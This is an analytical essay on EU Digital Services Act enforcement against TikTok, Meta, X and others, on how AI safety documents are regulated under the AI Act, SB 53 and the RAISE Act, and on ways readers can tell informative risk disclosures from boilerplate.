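The cases against social networks have not gone beyond preliminary findings, which the companies can still contest. These cases are also harder to prove, because no test can establish that a video feed is unsafe the way a laboratory test can for a charger.

In February 2026, after a two-year investigation, the Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not done enough to assess how features such as autoplay and infinite scroll could harm users' physical and mental health, according to the Associated Press' *EU accuses TikTok of 'addictive design' that harms children* (2026). It also found TikTok's safeguards too weak, because users can easily dismiss the screen-time tools and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. TikTok called the findings "categorically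 false" and promised to challenge them by every available means, DW reported.

The November findings are about "rabbit holes", in which the "For You" feed shows a user more and more videos on the same theme. According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), officials said they had analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. The officials were concerned about what dozens of these videos in a row might do to a teenager with an eating disorder, even though a single one is probably harmless.

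The Commission provisionally concluded that TikTok did not adequately assess this risk and that its attempts to vary the feed do too little. It also thinks the "not interested" button may not change what a user sees because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time. It wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal for recommendations, among other changes. TikTok replied that the Commission had made "fundamentally inaccurate" statements that distorted how the platform works.

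The ratings in TikTok's 2025 assessment help explain the complaint. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok acknowledged the risk of repeated exposure, which it calls "Concentrated Content", but rated it together with overuse, dangerous challenges and other problems. TikTok gave the whole group an inherent risk of "Medium-High" and a residual risk of "Medium".

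TikTok's main safeguard here is a set of models that avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes. Isola points out that TikTok supported the "Medium" rating with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Because the models act on videos that break no rule, those figures can't show whether the models work.

TikTok could test them by running simulated accounts with the models on and off. If accounts that had watched three videos about weight loss got 20 more among their next 50 recommendations with the models off, and 18 with them on, the safeguard would be almost useless. If the number fell to 3, TikTok would have good evidence for a lower rating. (These numbers are invented.)

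This analysis is Isola's, and the Commission's reasoning in the confidential file may differ. Article 34 requires a company to assess foreseeable harm, so the Commission would only have to show that TikTok did not examine the risk properly, not that TikTok made anyone ill.

### Meta: a known risk that hardly changed

In 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings on addictive design against Meta that resemble those against TikTok. It provisionally found that Meta had not considered features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and had "disregarded available information" about how long minors spend on Facebook and Instagram at night. The second finding, if true, is more damaging, because a company can't plead uncertainty when it left out data it had.

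The findings of 3 December 2026 concern fraud. The European Commission wrote in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU. The Commission thinks Meta did not properly assess how likely or severe this risk was, or study scammers' recurring tactics. In one common tactic, an AI-generated video shows a public figure who seems to have made money from an investment. People who click on it reach a fraudulent page that asks for their payment details.

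Meta's first published assessments already had a category for deceptive and misleading content. But in the Commission's provisional view, Meta failed to learn from experience after identifying the risk, which "remained largely unchanged" over Meta's first four annual reports. For example, Meta did not introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that scammers create to post large numbers of advertisements.

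An unchanged risk doesn't prove neglect, because scammers adapt and a platform may have to improve its defences each year just to keep losses steady. If that happened here, Meta should be able to show what it tried, what each measure achieved and why losses didn't fall. It can now examine the Commission's file and make that case in writing.

This is also the first of these findings based on comparing several years' reports. Such comparisons make copying last year's text riskier, since a paragraph that was adequate in 2023 could count against a company in 2026 if the problem has continued.

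### X: whether Grok needed an assessment before launch

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to the platform, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to users' well-being. The Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act* that these risks "seem to have materialised".

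The investigation also covers whether X sent the Commission the assessment that the DSA requires before some launches. A missing assessment should be easier to establish than a poor one, because the Commission knows whether it received a document. X could still argue that none was due because Grok's features were not likely to have a "critical impact" (a term the DSA does not define) on its risks.

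At the same time, the Commission extended its older case against X to cover all the systemic risks of its recommender systems, including a planned switch to a system based on Grok, according to Advanced Television's *EC probes Grok, X*. Earlier that month, X had announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. That may reduce the harm, but it doesn't show whether X assessed the feature beforehand. The Commission has made no finding against X on either point, and it was still investigating when X published its 2026 assessment.

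The closest precedent is the case over TikTok's rewards programme. That case ended when TikTok withdrew the programme, so the Commission never had to decide how thorough a risk assessment before launch must be. It may have to decide this in the Grok case.

### What counts as an inadequate assessment

The Commission has not published a general standard for risk assessments, but its decisions and findings amount to a partial one.

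| Fault in the assessment | Final decisions | Preliminary findings |
|---|---|---|
| General information instead of evidence about the service | Temu | None |
| Likelihood or severity of harm not properly assessed | Temu | Meta (scams) |
| Safeguards assumed to work better than they did | AliExpress | None |
| A single indicator that did not measure the claim | AliExpress | None |
| The service's own design not properly examined | Temu, AliExpress | TikTok, Meta (addictive design) |
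| Available evidence or known tactics ignored | None | Meta (both cases) |
| A known risk largely unchanged from year to year | None | Meta (scams) |

The most common fault is failing to examine the service's own design, and regulators cited it in both final decisions. The non-profit reviewers had criticized this since the first reports came out. A company whose assessment covers only dishonest sellers or malicious users now risks a fine.

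Both final decisions are about physical goods, where laboratory tests can give clear results. None of the findings is about how a company assessed its effect on elections or free expression, so companies still don't know what evidence would satisfy the Commission on those subjects. An EU court could also reject part of the Commission's reasoning if a company appeals.

### What the auditors had found

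The hired auditors gave the public little warning of these cases. Temu's duties began too late for the first round of audits, and the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok withheld their opinions on the risk duties. AliExpress did receive advice about its internal rules for new features, but that advice would not have revealed that the platform had too few moderators.

FTI's 2024 audit of X is the exception. It criticised how X had examined its own systems and measured its safeguards. These criticisms resemble the Commission's objections over Temu's recommender systems and AliExpress's single indicator, and FTI made them almost two years before the Commission fined either company. So an auditor can recognise these faults before a regulator defines them.

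The auditors and the Commission differed mainly in what they looked at. Most auditors checked procedures and paperwork, while the Commission bought chargers, watched which products AliExpress recommended and had specialists examine TikTok videos. The DSA gives auditors enough access to do much of this too.

The Commission could choose its targets and took 19 months to reach a decision on Temu and 28 on AliExpress, while an auditor has to cover dozens of duties in a single year. But buying and testing a few hundred products would not take an auditor long, and even a small sample would have shown whether Temu's estimate was badly wrong.

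### Who can act on a weak AI document

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can request documents and evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk and can restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

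The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission could therefore fine a developer for a poor assessment even if the developer handed over every document on time. The Commission must show that the breach was intentional or negligent, and it takes the developer's commitments under the Code of Practice into account when it sets the fine.

Under California's SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. A large developer can face this penalty if it fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own safety framework. The ban on false statements exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

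New York's RAISE Act will let the state's Attorney General seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the governor's December 2025 announcement. The Attorney General cannot bring a case under the law until it takes effect in January.

| Failure | Platforms, DSA | AI developers, AI Act | AI developers, California | AI developers, New York (from 2027) |
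|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not publishing a required document | Up to 6% of turnover | No general duty to publish; up to 3% or €15 million for withholding documents the Commission requests | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| A false or misleading statement | Up to 1% for a misleading answer to an information request | Up to 3% or €15 million for a misleading answer to such a request | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
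| A poor assessment | Up to 6% | Up to 3% or €15 million | No penalty as such | No penalty as such |

Under the AI Act, a developer with a yearly turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for a poor assessment. In California, the developer would be liable only if the assessment also involved one of the listed violations. If it called a risk low without any reasonable basis, for example, the Attorney General might treat that as a misleading statement, but the developer would probably not be liable for an assessment that was honest but shallow.

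California's approach also has the side effect of making precise promises legally riskier than vague ones, because the state can penalize a developer for breaking its own framework. A prosecutor could check Google DeepMind's old threshold of "2x" the 2020–2024 rate of AI progress much more easily than one based on "historical rates." The law requires the framework to cover certain subjects, but it doesn't limit how loosely a company can write about them.

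The closest thing to a test so far is a dispute over this kind of wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high hacking ability. Fortune reported that OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law. The Attorney General does not appear to have brought a case.

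The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone under the AI Act either, which is unsurprising after four months. The first ruling on an AI company's risk assessment may instead come under the DSA, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. If OpenAI's first assessment relies on general information about chatbots, as Temu's did about online shopping, OpenAI could face a fine of up to 6% of its turnover.

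## What the platform record predicts for AI safety documents

Six features of the DSA regime probably helped make the platforms' reports uninformative, and most of those features also apply to AI developers. On that evidence, AI safety documents will grow longer and more alike once the law requires them, but not much easier to check. This forecast could easily be wrong, mainly because outsiders can test an AI model themselves. The first direct test of the forecast will be ChatGPT, for which OpenAI must soon write a DSA risk assessment, though the public may not see one until April 2028.

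### Six likely causes of boilerplate

Platforms designed the scales on which they rated their own risks, and auditors mostly accepted the companies' readings of unclear legal terms. AI developers also write their own capability thresholds. Mathias Vermeulen of the consultancy AWO described AI as an industry "used to voluntary AI-safety frameworks and self-defined benchmarks", according to PYMNTS. The EU Code of Practice calls for measurable risk tiers, but each developer still decides what to measure. Regulators could be more specific. Hacker and colleagues cite a comparison with finance, where supervisors of systemic risk have fairly explicit mandates and sets of indicators.

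Specific admissions can give regulators and parents' lawyers evidence against a company, though nobody has tested how much this affects what companies write. The incentive to be vague seems at least as strong for AI developers in California, where precise promises are legally riskier than vague ones. In the EU, the Temu fine made vagueness risky too. A developer may therefore have reason to be more specific with the AI Office than with the public in California.

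Redaction accounts for less of what is missing from the public reports than observers expected. Before the Commission had designated any service, DSA Observatory's *Counting the days* warned that companies could use the exception for confidential information to remove most of the valuable content from their public reports. In the first round, only two companies visibly blacked out passages, and the public versions seem to have been close to the full ones. Omissions may be a bigger problem for AI, because the Code lets developers publish summaries, and readers of a summary can't see where material was left out.

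Platforms hire their own auditors, which probably puts pressure on the auditors but doesn't decide every case. X replaced the auditor that had criticised it, and the new one gave no opinion on the duties concerned. But Pornhub kept its auditor after failing on age verification, and 17 of the 19 services with two published rounds of audits kept theirs, although nearly every first-round audit was negative overall. AI developers have even more control than platforms over who checks them and what the public learns.

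Differing formats make the documents hard to compare. Each platform categorizes its risks differently, and Scott found that differing reporting periods alone made it impossible to compare the first audits. AI developers likewise choose their own tests and settings. The STREAM checklist would make their reports on chemical and biological tests more alike, but developers don't have to follow it.

Finally, readers lack data. Only TikTok can see what its recommender shows across millions of private feeds. AI is partly different because outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see other people's conversations with it or how the developer's staff use unreleased models.

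### Predictions and what would refute them

Each cause implies a prediction about AI developers' documents. The deadline for the predictions in the table is the end of 2028, when California's law will have applied for three years and ChatGPT's first public DSA assessment should be available.

| Cause | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies choose their own yardsticks | Developers keep different thresholds for the same danger, mostly without numbers | Three large developers adopt the same test and trigger score for one danger, and keep it after a model reaches that score |
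| Admissions create legal exposure | Revisions of safety frameworks weaken more existing commitments than they strengthen | Strengthened commitments outnumber weakened ones for two years running |
| The public gets a reduced version | Regulators receive more test detail each year, while public documents gain little | Most signatories of the Code publish full Model Reports with every cut marked |
| The company hires the checker | Hired evaluators almost never publicly oppose a release | A developer publishes an evaluator's objection to a release and hires the same evaluator again |
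| Formats differ | Documents grow longer and share more headings, but their results remain hard to compare | Most large developers report the same tests with the same settings |
| Readers lack data | Documents stay weakest on internal use and on harm in real use | Several developers publish yearly rates of such harm, with denominators and a way to check them |

Some of these predictions would be weak evidence even if they came true. System cards had passed a hundred pages before any law required them, so further growth wouldn't show that the law caused it. California's rules offer a better comparison, because developers with revenue above $500 million have more extensive duties than smaller ones. If only the larger companies' documents grew, the law would be a more likely cause. But few companies are that large, and they also have more staff to write long documents.

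Agreement between evaluators and developers is also hard to interpret, because a careful developer might delay a release until its evaluator is satisfied, and the public would then see no disagreement. Readers could therefore conclude little from the absence of a published objection, although finding one would be strong evidence against the prediction.

Zhu's count of revisions already gives some support to the prediction about weakened commitments. Tests of that prediction should count newly added commitments separately, because a company that dropped two vague promises and added ten precise ones could otherwise appear to be weakening its commitments.

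### Why AI developers' documents could turn out better

The best reason for optimism is that many people can test a model. On the day of a release, a researcher can send it a hundred harmful requests and compare its refusal rate with the one in the system card. Researchers who had built a virology test did something similar when they published o3's score on a harder version of the test than the one OpenAI had reported. A developer that publishes a flattering number therefore risks a quick public correction.

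This advantage has limits. Capability tests often require a version of the model without safeguards, which a company that keeps its model private can refuse to provide. Outsiders also can't test whether staff followed the safety framework. And platforms are partly open to testing too, since the Commission bought chargers on Temu and auditors could run simulated accounts on TikTok. But testing a model is usually cheaper and doesn't require imitating a social network's users for weeks.

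Some AI developers also started writing these documents before any law required them. Customers, employees and governments have to decide whether to trust these developers with powerful systems, so the developers gain from being believed. This gives them a reason to publish awkward results, as Anthropic did with its reports on models that acted on outside systems.

But leading developers have also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, and developers generally publish much more about capabilities than about risks. Concern for reputation may therefore lead a few developers to write very good documents without improving the typical one. Reputation could also matter less once publication is compulsory, because having a safety framework will no longer set a company apart.

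### Why they could turn out worse

AI developers release models much more often than platforms write risk assessments. A developer that releases a model every two months must write six system cards for every report a platform writes, so its staff will be tempted to reuse text and test only what they tested last time. Outside evaluators also have less time before each release. But frequent documents give readers more chances to spot a change, and developers can correct an error in one card within weeks.

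AI developers also have better reasons for secrecy than platforms do, since details of how a model was tested for weapons capabilities could help an attacker. An honest developer and an evasive one may therefore publish the same short paragraph. The gap between the private and public versions of safety documents will probably grow, but it will be weaker evidence of bad faith than it would be for a platform.

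There are no recorded cases of the worst AI harms, so incidents are unlikely to show that a developer's threshold was too high until it is too late. Developers have less excuse for omitting figures on more common harms, such as fraud and hacking, because those cases can be counted.

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each difference makes each prediction "more" or "less" likely to come true. A dash means the difference has little effect.

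| Prediction | Outsiders can test models | Developers gain from being believed | Short release cycles | Dangerous information | No record of the worst harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds stay different and mostly without numbers | – | – | – | More | More |
| Revisions weaken more commitments than they strengthen | – | Less | More | – | More |
| Public documents fall behind private ones | Less | Less | – | More | – |
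| Hired evaluators rarely oppose a release in public | Less | Less | More | More | – |
| Documents are longer and more alike but hard to compare | Less | Less | More | More | More |
| Internal use and real harm stay the weakest subjects | – | Less | More | – | More |

Outside testing doesn't affect half of these predictions, because they concern how a company behaves and testing only shows what a model does. The prediction about thresholds is the most likely to hold, since neither of the two hopeful differences weakens it much and a common threshold would require competitors to agree on what counts as too dangerous.

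### How weak the inference is

The platform record covers about 25 services and three or four rounds of reports, and most reviewers looked at the same five platforms. All of these platforms faced all six causes at once, so nobody can tell which mattered most or whether removing one would have helped. Better guidance might fix AI documents if the main cause was the lack of a common standard, but it might achieve very little if the main cause was fear of lawsuits.

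A company's own choices also matter, since X published its full rating grid and its competitors under the same law mostly didn't. The predictions above could also be wrong, because they rest on a sensible reading of the law and of the companies' incentives, as did the mistaken forecast about redaction.

AI safety documents also differ from platform reports in what they assess. Hacker and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that the AI Act treats systemic risk as a property of a model, while many harms arise in the product built on it. A Model Report could therefore describe the model precisely and still miss what happens when millions of people use it. Platform reports are no guide to how serious that problem will be, because they describe services already in use.

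The platform record is a reason to start sceptical, but a modest amount of direct evidence about AI developers should outweigh it. If several developers published documents that outsiders could check and found accurate, those would be better evidence than many weak reports from social networks.

### ChatGPT enters the platform regime

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, beginning the first test relevant to both platforms and AI labs. Until then, the category contained only Google Search and Bing. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, up from 120.4 million six months earlier and far above the threshold of 45 million. The Commission has not endorsed the method OpenAI used to calculate this figure.

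OpenAI already writes system cards, so readers will be able to compare them with its DSA assessment, which covers closely related technology. If the assessment gives fewer measured results than the system cards on a subject both cover, the legal regime is a more likely explanation than an inability to produce them. If the assessment is just as specific, the platform record is probably a poor guide to AI developers. The comparison won't be perfect, because damage to public debate is harder to measure than whether a model refuses a request.

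Companies published weak risk assessments for years, and the Commission did not fine anyone for one until May 2026. This early record casts doubt on Vermeulen's prediction, reported by PYMNTS, that the DSA would force a change and that OpenAI "won't be able to get away with a simple copy/paste job". However, OpenAI is starting after the Temu and AliExpress decisions, so it has more reason to be careful than Facebook or TikTok had in 2023.

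OpenAI must assess the same categories of risk as any other designated service. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), this could mean examining how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, which affects both the accuracy of its answers and how many readers news publishers lose. OpenAI must also assess its advertising system and keep a public repository of advertisements. ChatGPT began to show advertisements to some European users only in August, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

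The duty to assess new features before launch may be the hardest to apply. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* points out that AI services change quickly through model updates and that OpenAI has little guidance to follow. A new model could change ChatGPT's answers on every subject at once, so it seems likely to count as a change with a "critical impact". Before the designation, MLex suggested that the DSA could slow OpenAI's model updates. OpenAI could avoid much of any delay by treating most updates as minor. The European Commission expects companies to publish these pre-launch assessments with the yearly one, so readers should eventually be able to count the updates OpenAI thought important enough to assess.

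### Whether the chat function counts

The European Commission described ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts "including by searching the web", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The Commission had still not published the designation decision when it updated its list of services on 6 November, so outsiders can't check exactly what the decision covers.

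On a narrow reading, the DSA doesn't cover most ChatGPT conversations. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, relays an example from Politico. If a user asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election, the DSA should apply. If the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for, it may not, even though ChatGPT could give false information in either answer. OpenAI's user figure supports this reading because it counts only people who use search. The Snapchat precedent also supports it, because the Commission designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging service. The legal scholar Barata, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU weighs regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT under the DSA*, objected before the designation that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search.

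Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, take the broadest view. They argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it answers without looking anything up, because its model has absorbed patterns from much of the internet and serves the same need for information. They also compare custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can build for particular purposes, to an online platform. The DSA counts a search engine's users by whether they see "indexed" information, and a trained model has no index in the ordinary sense, but Lorente and Gardhouse argue that its stored patterns do a similar job. If so, almost any chatbot that answers questions would be a search engine.

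Vermeulen and Lemoine make the more modest argument that the chat function could be one of the "related systems" that Article 34 requires a company to assess along with its service. This is more convincing, because it doesn't require anyone to call a conversation a search. The Commission has also claimed the power to investigate "any related system", according to the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026).

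Assessing search alone would also be hard. The software automatically searches the web for about 46% of prompts, according to a 2025 figure that Lorente and Gardhouse cite. A single conversation could move in and out of the DSA's scope several times without the user noticing.

The outcome will strongly affect how useful the assessment is. If OpenAI covers only search, its report could be precise and honest but still omit some of the risks people most want to know about, such as unhealthy attachment to chatbots and conversations about suicide. Google added both to its own assessment in 2026.

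Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers are other people's content, for which platforms have some legal protection. But the search label reduces what OpenAI must publish. Under Article 42, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, only very large platforms must break down their moderation staff and accuracy figures by EU language.

### When the first report is due

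OpenAI's duties, like those of the other designated services, begin four months after notification, "i.e. by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Press accounts disagree about the date. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, gives the end of November in one place but four months in another, while PPC Land gives the end of December.

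The exact day ChatGPT's duties start depends on when OpenAI received the decision. The Commission designated the first services on 25 April 2023, and their first audits were due between 28 August and 4 September 2024, depending on when each company acknowledged receipt. That implies a delay of three to ten days. ChatGPT's duties would start on 31 December 2026 without any delay, or between about 3 and 10 January 2027 with a similar one.

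| Step | Rule | Approximate deadline for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| First risk assessment | By the day the duties apply, four months after notification (Articles 33 and 34) | Early January 2027 |
| First transparency report under the heavier rules | Two months later (Article 42) | Early March 2027 |
| First audit report | One year after the duties apply (Article 37) | Early January 2028 |
| First public risk assessment and audit | Three months after OpenAI receives the audit (Article 42) | Early April 2028 |

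The first public report should therefore appear about 19 months after the designation, or sooner if the auditor finishes early. It will probably be OpenAI's second assessment, since the company can keep its first assessment private.

The timing of OpenAI's first published assessment will be an early test of whether AI developers gain enough from being believed to publish more than they must. If OpenAI publishes it in early 2027, that would be some evidence that they do. Waiting until 2028 would be less informative, because most companies follow the legal timetable.

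### Researchers' new right to data

Once the duties apply, outside researchers can request data from OpenAI in two ways under Article 40 of the DSA, so they may not have to wait for the report.

Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator that helps to supervise ChatGPT, explains in *Vetted Researcher Data Access* that researchers apply directly to the company for data that is already publicly accessible. Researchers at non-profit organisations can apply too. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect personal data and study systemic risks, according to the European Commission (2025). This route works well for public posts on a social network, but it will probably produce little from ChatGPT because most conversations there are private.

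OpenAI's internal data is available only to vetted researchers, who must belong to a research organisation. They submit a proposal to a national regulator, and the Irish regulator decides whether to send OpenAI a formal request. OpenAI can ask for changes, and mediation may follow.

*The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) identifies a basic problem with this procedure: researchers must specify the data they want, but they can't know what a company collects. The paper also predicts that most applications will end up with the Irish and Dutch regulators, which could overwhelm them. In Germany, researchers had withdrawn six of the eight applications that the regulator received by the end of 2025, PPC Land reports.

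System cards may make this easier for ChatGPT, because they name many of the tests and filters OpenAI uses. A researcher who knows that a filter exists can ask how often it was triggered. For an election study, a researcher could request the share of political questions in the final week that led to a web search and the sources cited, then compare the answers with and without a search. This would also help show whether it makes sense to regulate the two functions separately.

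The non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-generated summaries take readers away from news sites, Vermeulen and Lemoine report. If a comparable request to OpenAI succeeds in 2027, researchers could have their own figures to compare with the company's when its first public assessment appears.

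## How to tell an informative safety document from boilerplate

A passage in a safety document is informative, rather than boilerplate, to the extent that it would have read differently if the facts had been different. Snap's risk assessment, for example, mentions Family Center, its main tool for parents, more than 40 times. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk 2* (2026) compares Snap's and YouTube's assessments with evidence from US lawsuits. It cites court documents indicating that only 0.33% of Snapchat's teenage users had enrolled in Family Center. Snap could have mentioned the tool just as often if 33% had enrolled, so the mentions don't show how widely it was used.

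Readers can apply this definition without inside knowledge by asking whether the company could have written the same sentence if its service or model were much worse than it claims. It could still have written "We take the safety of young people seriously," along with most sentences that would fit a competitor equally well.

### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians express the same idea as a likelihood ratio. For a safety document, it is the chance that the company would publish a passage if its system is safe, divided by the chance that it would publish the same passage if the system is not safe:

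likelihood ratio = P(passage | safe) ÷ P(passage | not safe)

To update a belief, the reader multiplies the odds that the system is safe by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. A ratio of 20 is strong evidence of safety, and a ratio of 1/20 is equally strong evidence of danger.

Suppose a reader thinks a model's filter against weapons requests has a 50% chance of working, and the developer writes that its safeguards are "robust". If developers with a working filter write this 95% of the time and developers with a poor one write it 90% of the time, the statement multiplies the odds that the filter works by 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06. The reader's confidence rises to about 51%.

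Now suppose the reader looks for the share of harmful requests that the filter missed in testing. All the percentages here are invented.

| What the developer publishes | Chance if the filter works | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Reader's confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss rate below 1% | 60% | 3% | 20 | 95% |
| A higher miss rate | 1% | 9% | 0.11 | 10% |
| No miss rate | 39% | 88% | 0.44 | 31% |

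The last row shows that a missing number is evidence too. It is weaker evidence than a bad number because some careful developers also keep their results private.

Nobody knows the true percentages, but readers can still ask how hard it would be for a developer with a poor filter to publish the same passage. Selective reporting makes it much easier. If a poor filter has a 3% chance of passing any one test, a developer that runs 20 independent tests and publishes only the best result has a 46% chance of getting a pass to report (1 − 0.97^20). Even if a good filter always passes, a developer with a good filter is then only about 2 times as likely to have a pass to report as one with a poor filter, down from 33 times with a single test.

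Readers should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. They can multiply the likelihood ratios of two passages only if the passages are independent, so ten confident sentences about one test provide no more evidence than the test itself.

### What accounting research has measured

Since 2005, American public companies have had to describe their most significant risks in a section of the annual report called Item 1A. Their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told them to avoid risks that could apply to any firm, but critics still complain of boilerplate. Accounting researchers have tested this complaint on thousands of reports, using share prices as some indication of whether investors learned anything.

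*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) measured how specific the risk sections of 14,865 annual reports were. Software counted names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divided the total by the number of words. For example, it would count "Microsoft" but not "one supplier". The average was about five specific items per 100 words. Accounting students also rated 94 of the sections by hand, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the software's, so the measure captures part of what readers mean by "specific".

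Share prices moved slightly more after a company published a more specific report. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity was associated with an extra move of 0.08 percentage points over three days, compared with an average move of 4%. The association was stronger for figures than for names. Hope and colleagues also applied each company's 2006 score to its reports from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the section, and the association disappeared. This makes it less likely that the score merely identified companies with more volatile share prices.

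Specific text also seems to have helped professional readers. Analysts at Morgan Stanley gave an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation for each company. A wide gap should mean the share price could end up far from the analyst's central forecast. In a smaller sample of 627 observations, the gap was a reliable guide to this only for companies with highly specific risk sections.

*Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) measured how much companies changed their reports from one year to the next, using US filings from 1995 to 2014. Companies that changed their text later had lower profits and went bankrupt more often. An investor who bought shares in companies that left their reports alone and bet against those that changed them would have earned 0.34% to 0.58% a month more than standard models predict. For changes in the risk section, the figure was 1.88% a month, but this is the most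 striking of several results for different parts of the report, so it probably overstates what an investor could expect in future.

Most investors missed these changes when the reports came out. The medical company Baxter warned in its 2008 report of possible "additional charges" over its Colleague infusion pump. Its 2009 report, published in February 2010, warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments", and mentioned the pump almost three times as often. The share price hardly reacted to the 2009 report, but it fell by more than 20% over two weeks in late April and early May, around the time of news reports about tighter rules for such pumps and a recall of Baxter's.

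A third measure is how closely a company's wording matches that of others in its industry. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) treats this as separate from vagueness, since a company can copy a specific sentence or write an original vague one. Companies with more standardised risk sections were less likely to receive an SEC letter criticising them. The SEC's reviewers specialise by industry, so they may come to treat whatever most companies write as adequate. The EU's AI Office could do the same, because it will read documents from a few developers that all follow one Code.

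Some evidence doesn't support the critics. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) found that companies facing more risk disclosed more risk factors, and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. A company's choice of subjects can therefore be informative even if its sentences are dull. Later research suggests that investors respond less to unexpected risk disclosures than they used to.

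### What carries over to safety documents

Researchers could calculate all three measures for risk assessments and system cards, but companies could manipulate each of them.

| Measure | Possible use in safety documents | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of names and figures | Find sections with hardly any facts about the service or model | Add dates, partners and office locations that have nothing to do with the risk |
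| Similarity to last year's text | Find changes worth reading, and old text about a problem that has grown | Reword everything, so that one important change is hard to find |
| Similarity to competitors' text | Find passages that could describe any company | Have a language model paraphrase the standard wording |

The first measure would also need changing, because it doesn't count plain numbers. It would give zero to "The filter missed 8,000 of 20,000 harmful videos" and a very high score to "On 3 March 2026, our Dublin team met Europol", which has no information about how safe the service is. A better version would count results, denominators and comparisons.

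Similarity between companies' safety documents isn't always a fault. If every developer reported the same test with the same settings, their documents would look alike and be more useful as a result. Researchers should therefore compare the claims and ignore shared headings and definitions.

The biggest difference is that safety documents have no equivalent of a share price. Investors lose money if they misread a risk section, but the people harmed by a platform or a model mostly aren't shareholders, and the worst harms may never occur. Researchers could instead check whether documents with more specific claims are followed by fewer fines, incidents or corrections, but so far they have too few cases to learn much.

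The finding on changed text is probably the most useful for readers now, since Zhu found that most changes to existing commitments in AI safety frameworks weakened, removed or moved them. Because a framework contains promises, while an annual report is mostly descriptive, a change to a framework may show what a company wants to do more than what it has learned. A reader with an hour may learn more by comparing two editions than by reading the latest one in full.

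### Eight tests for a reader

These tests pick out passages that a company with a poor safeguard would find hard or costly to write.

| Test | What to look for | How a company could pass it without informing anyone |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold stated in advance | An earlier, dated document that sets out which result would change a decision | Set the threshold where no result will reach it |
| A result against the author | A finding that cost the company something | Admit a trivial fault |
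| A number with its denominator | The count and the total it belongs to | Choose a flattering total |
| A change since the last edition | The old text or figure, the new one and the reason | List spelling corrections and omit a weakened promise |
| A decision that the assessment altered | What the company had planned and what it did instead | Cite a decision it had already made |
| A reviewer's dissent | The reviewer's name, the objection and the company's answer | Print a minor quibble |
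| A count of withheld material | How many tests or findings are missing, and why | Count pages instead of findings |
| A way to check | Enough detail for an outsider, auditor or regulator to prove the claim wrong | Refer to data that nobody else may see |

TikTok's count of 75.7 million videos labelled as AI-generated doesn't show what share of such videos it labelled, since Scott and Jahangir couldn't tell whether the count covered all AI-generated content on the platform. The share would be about three-quarters if users uploaded 100 million AI-generated videos, but less than 8% if they uploaded a billion.

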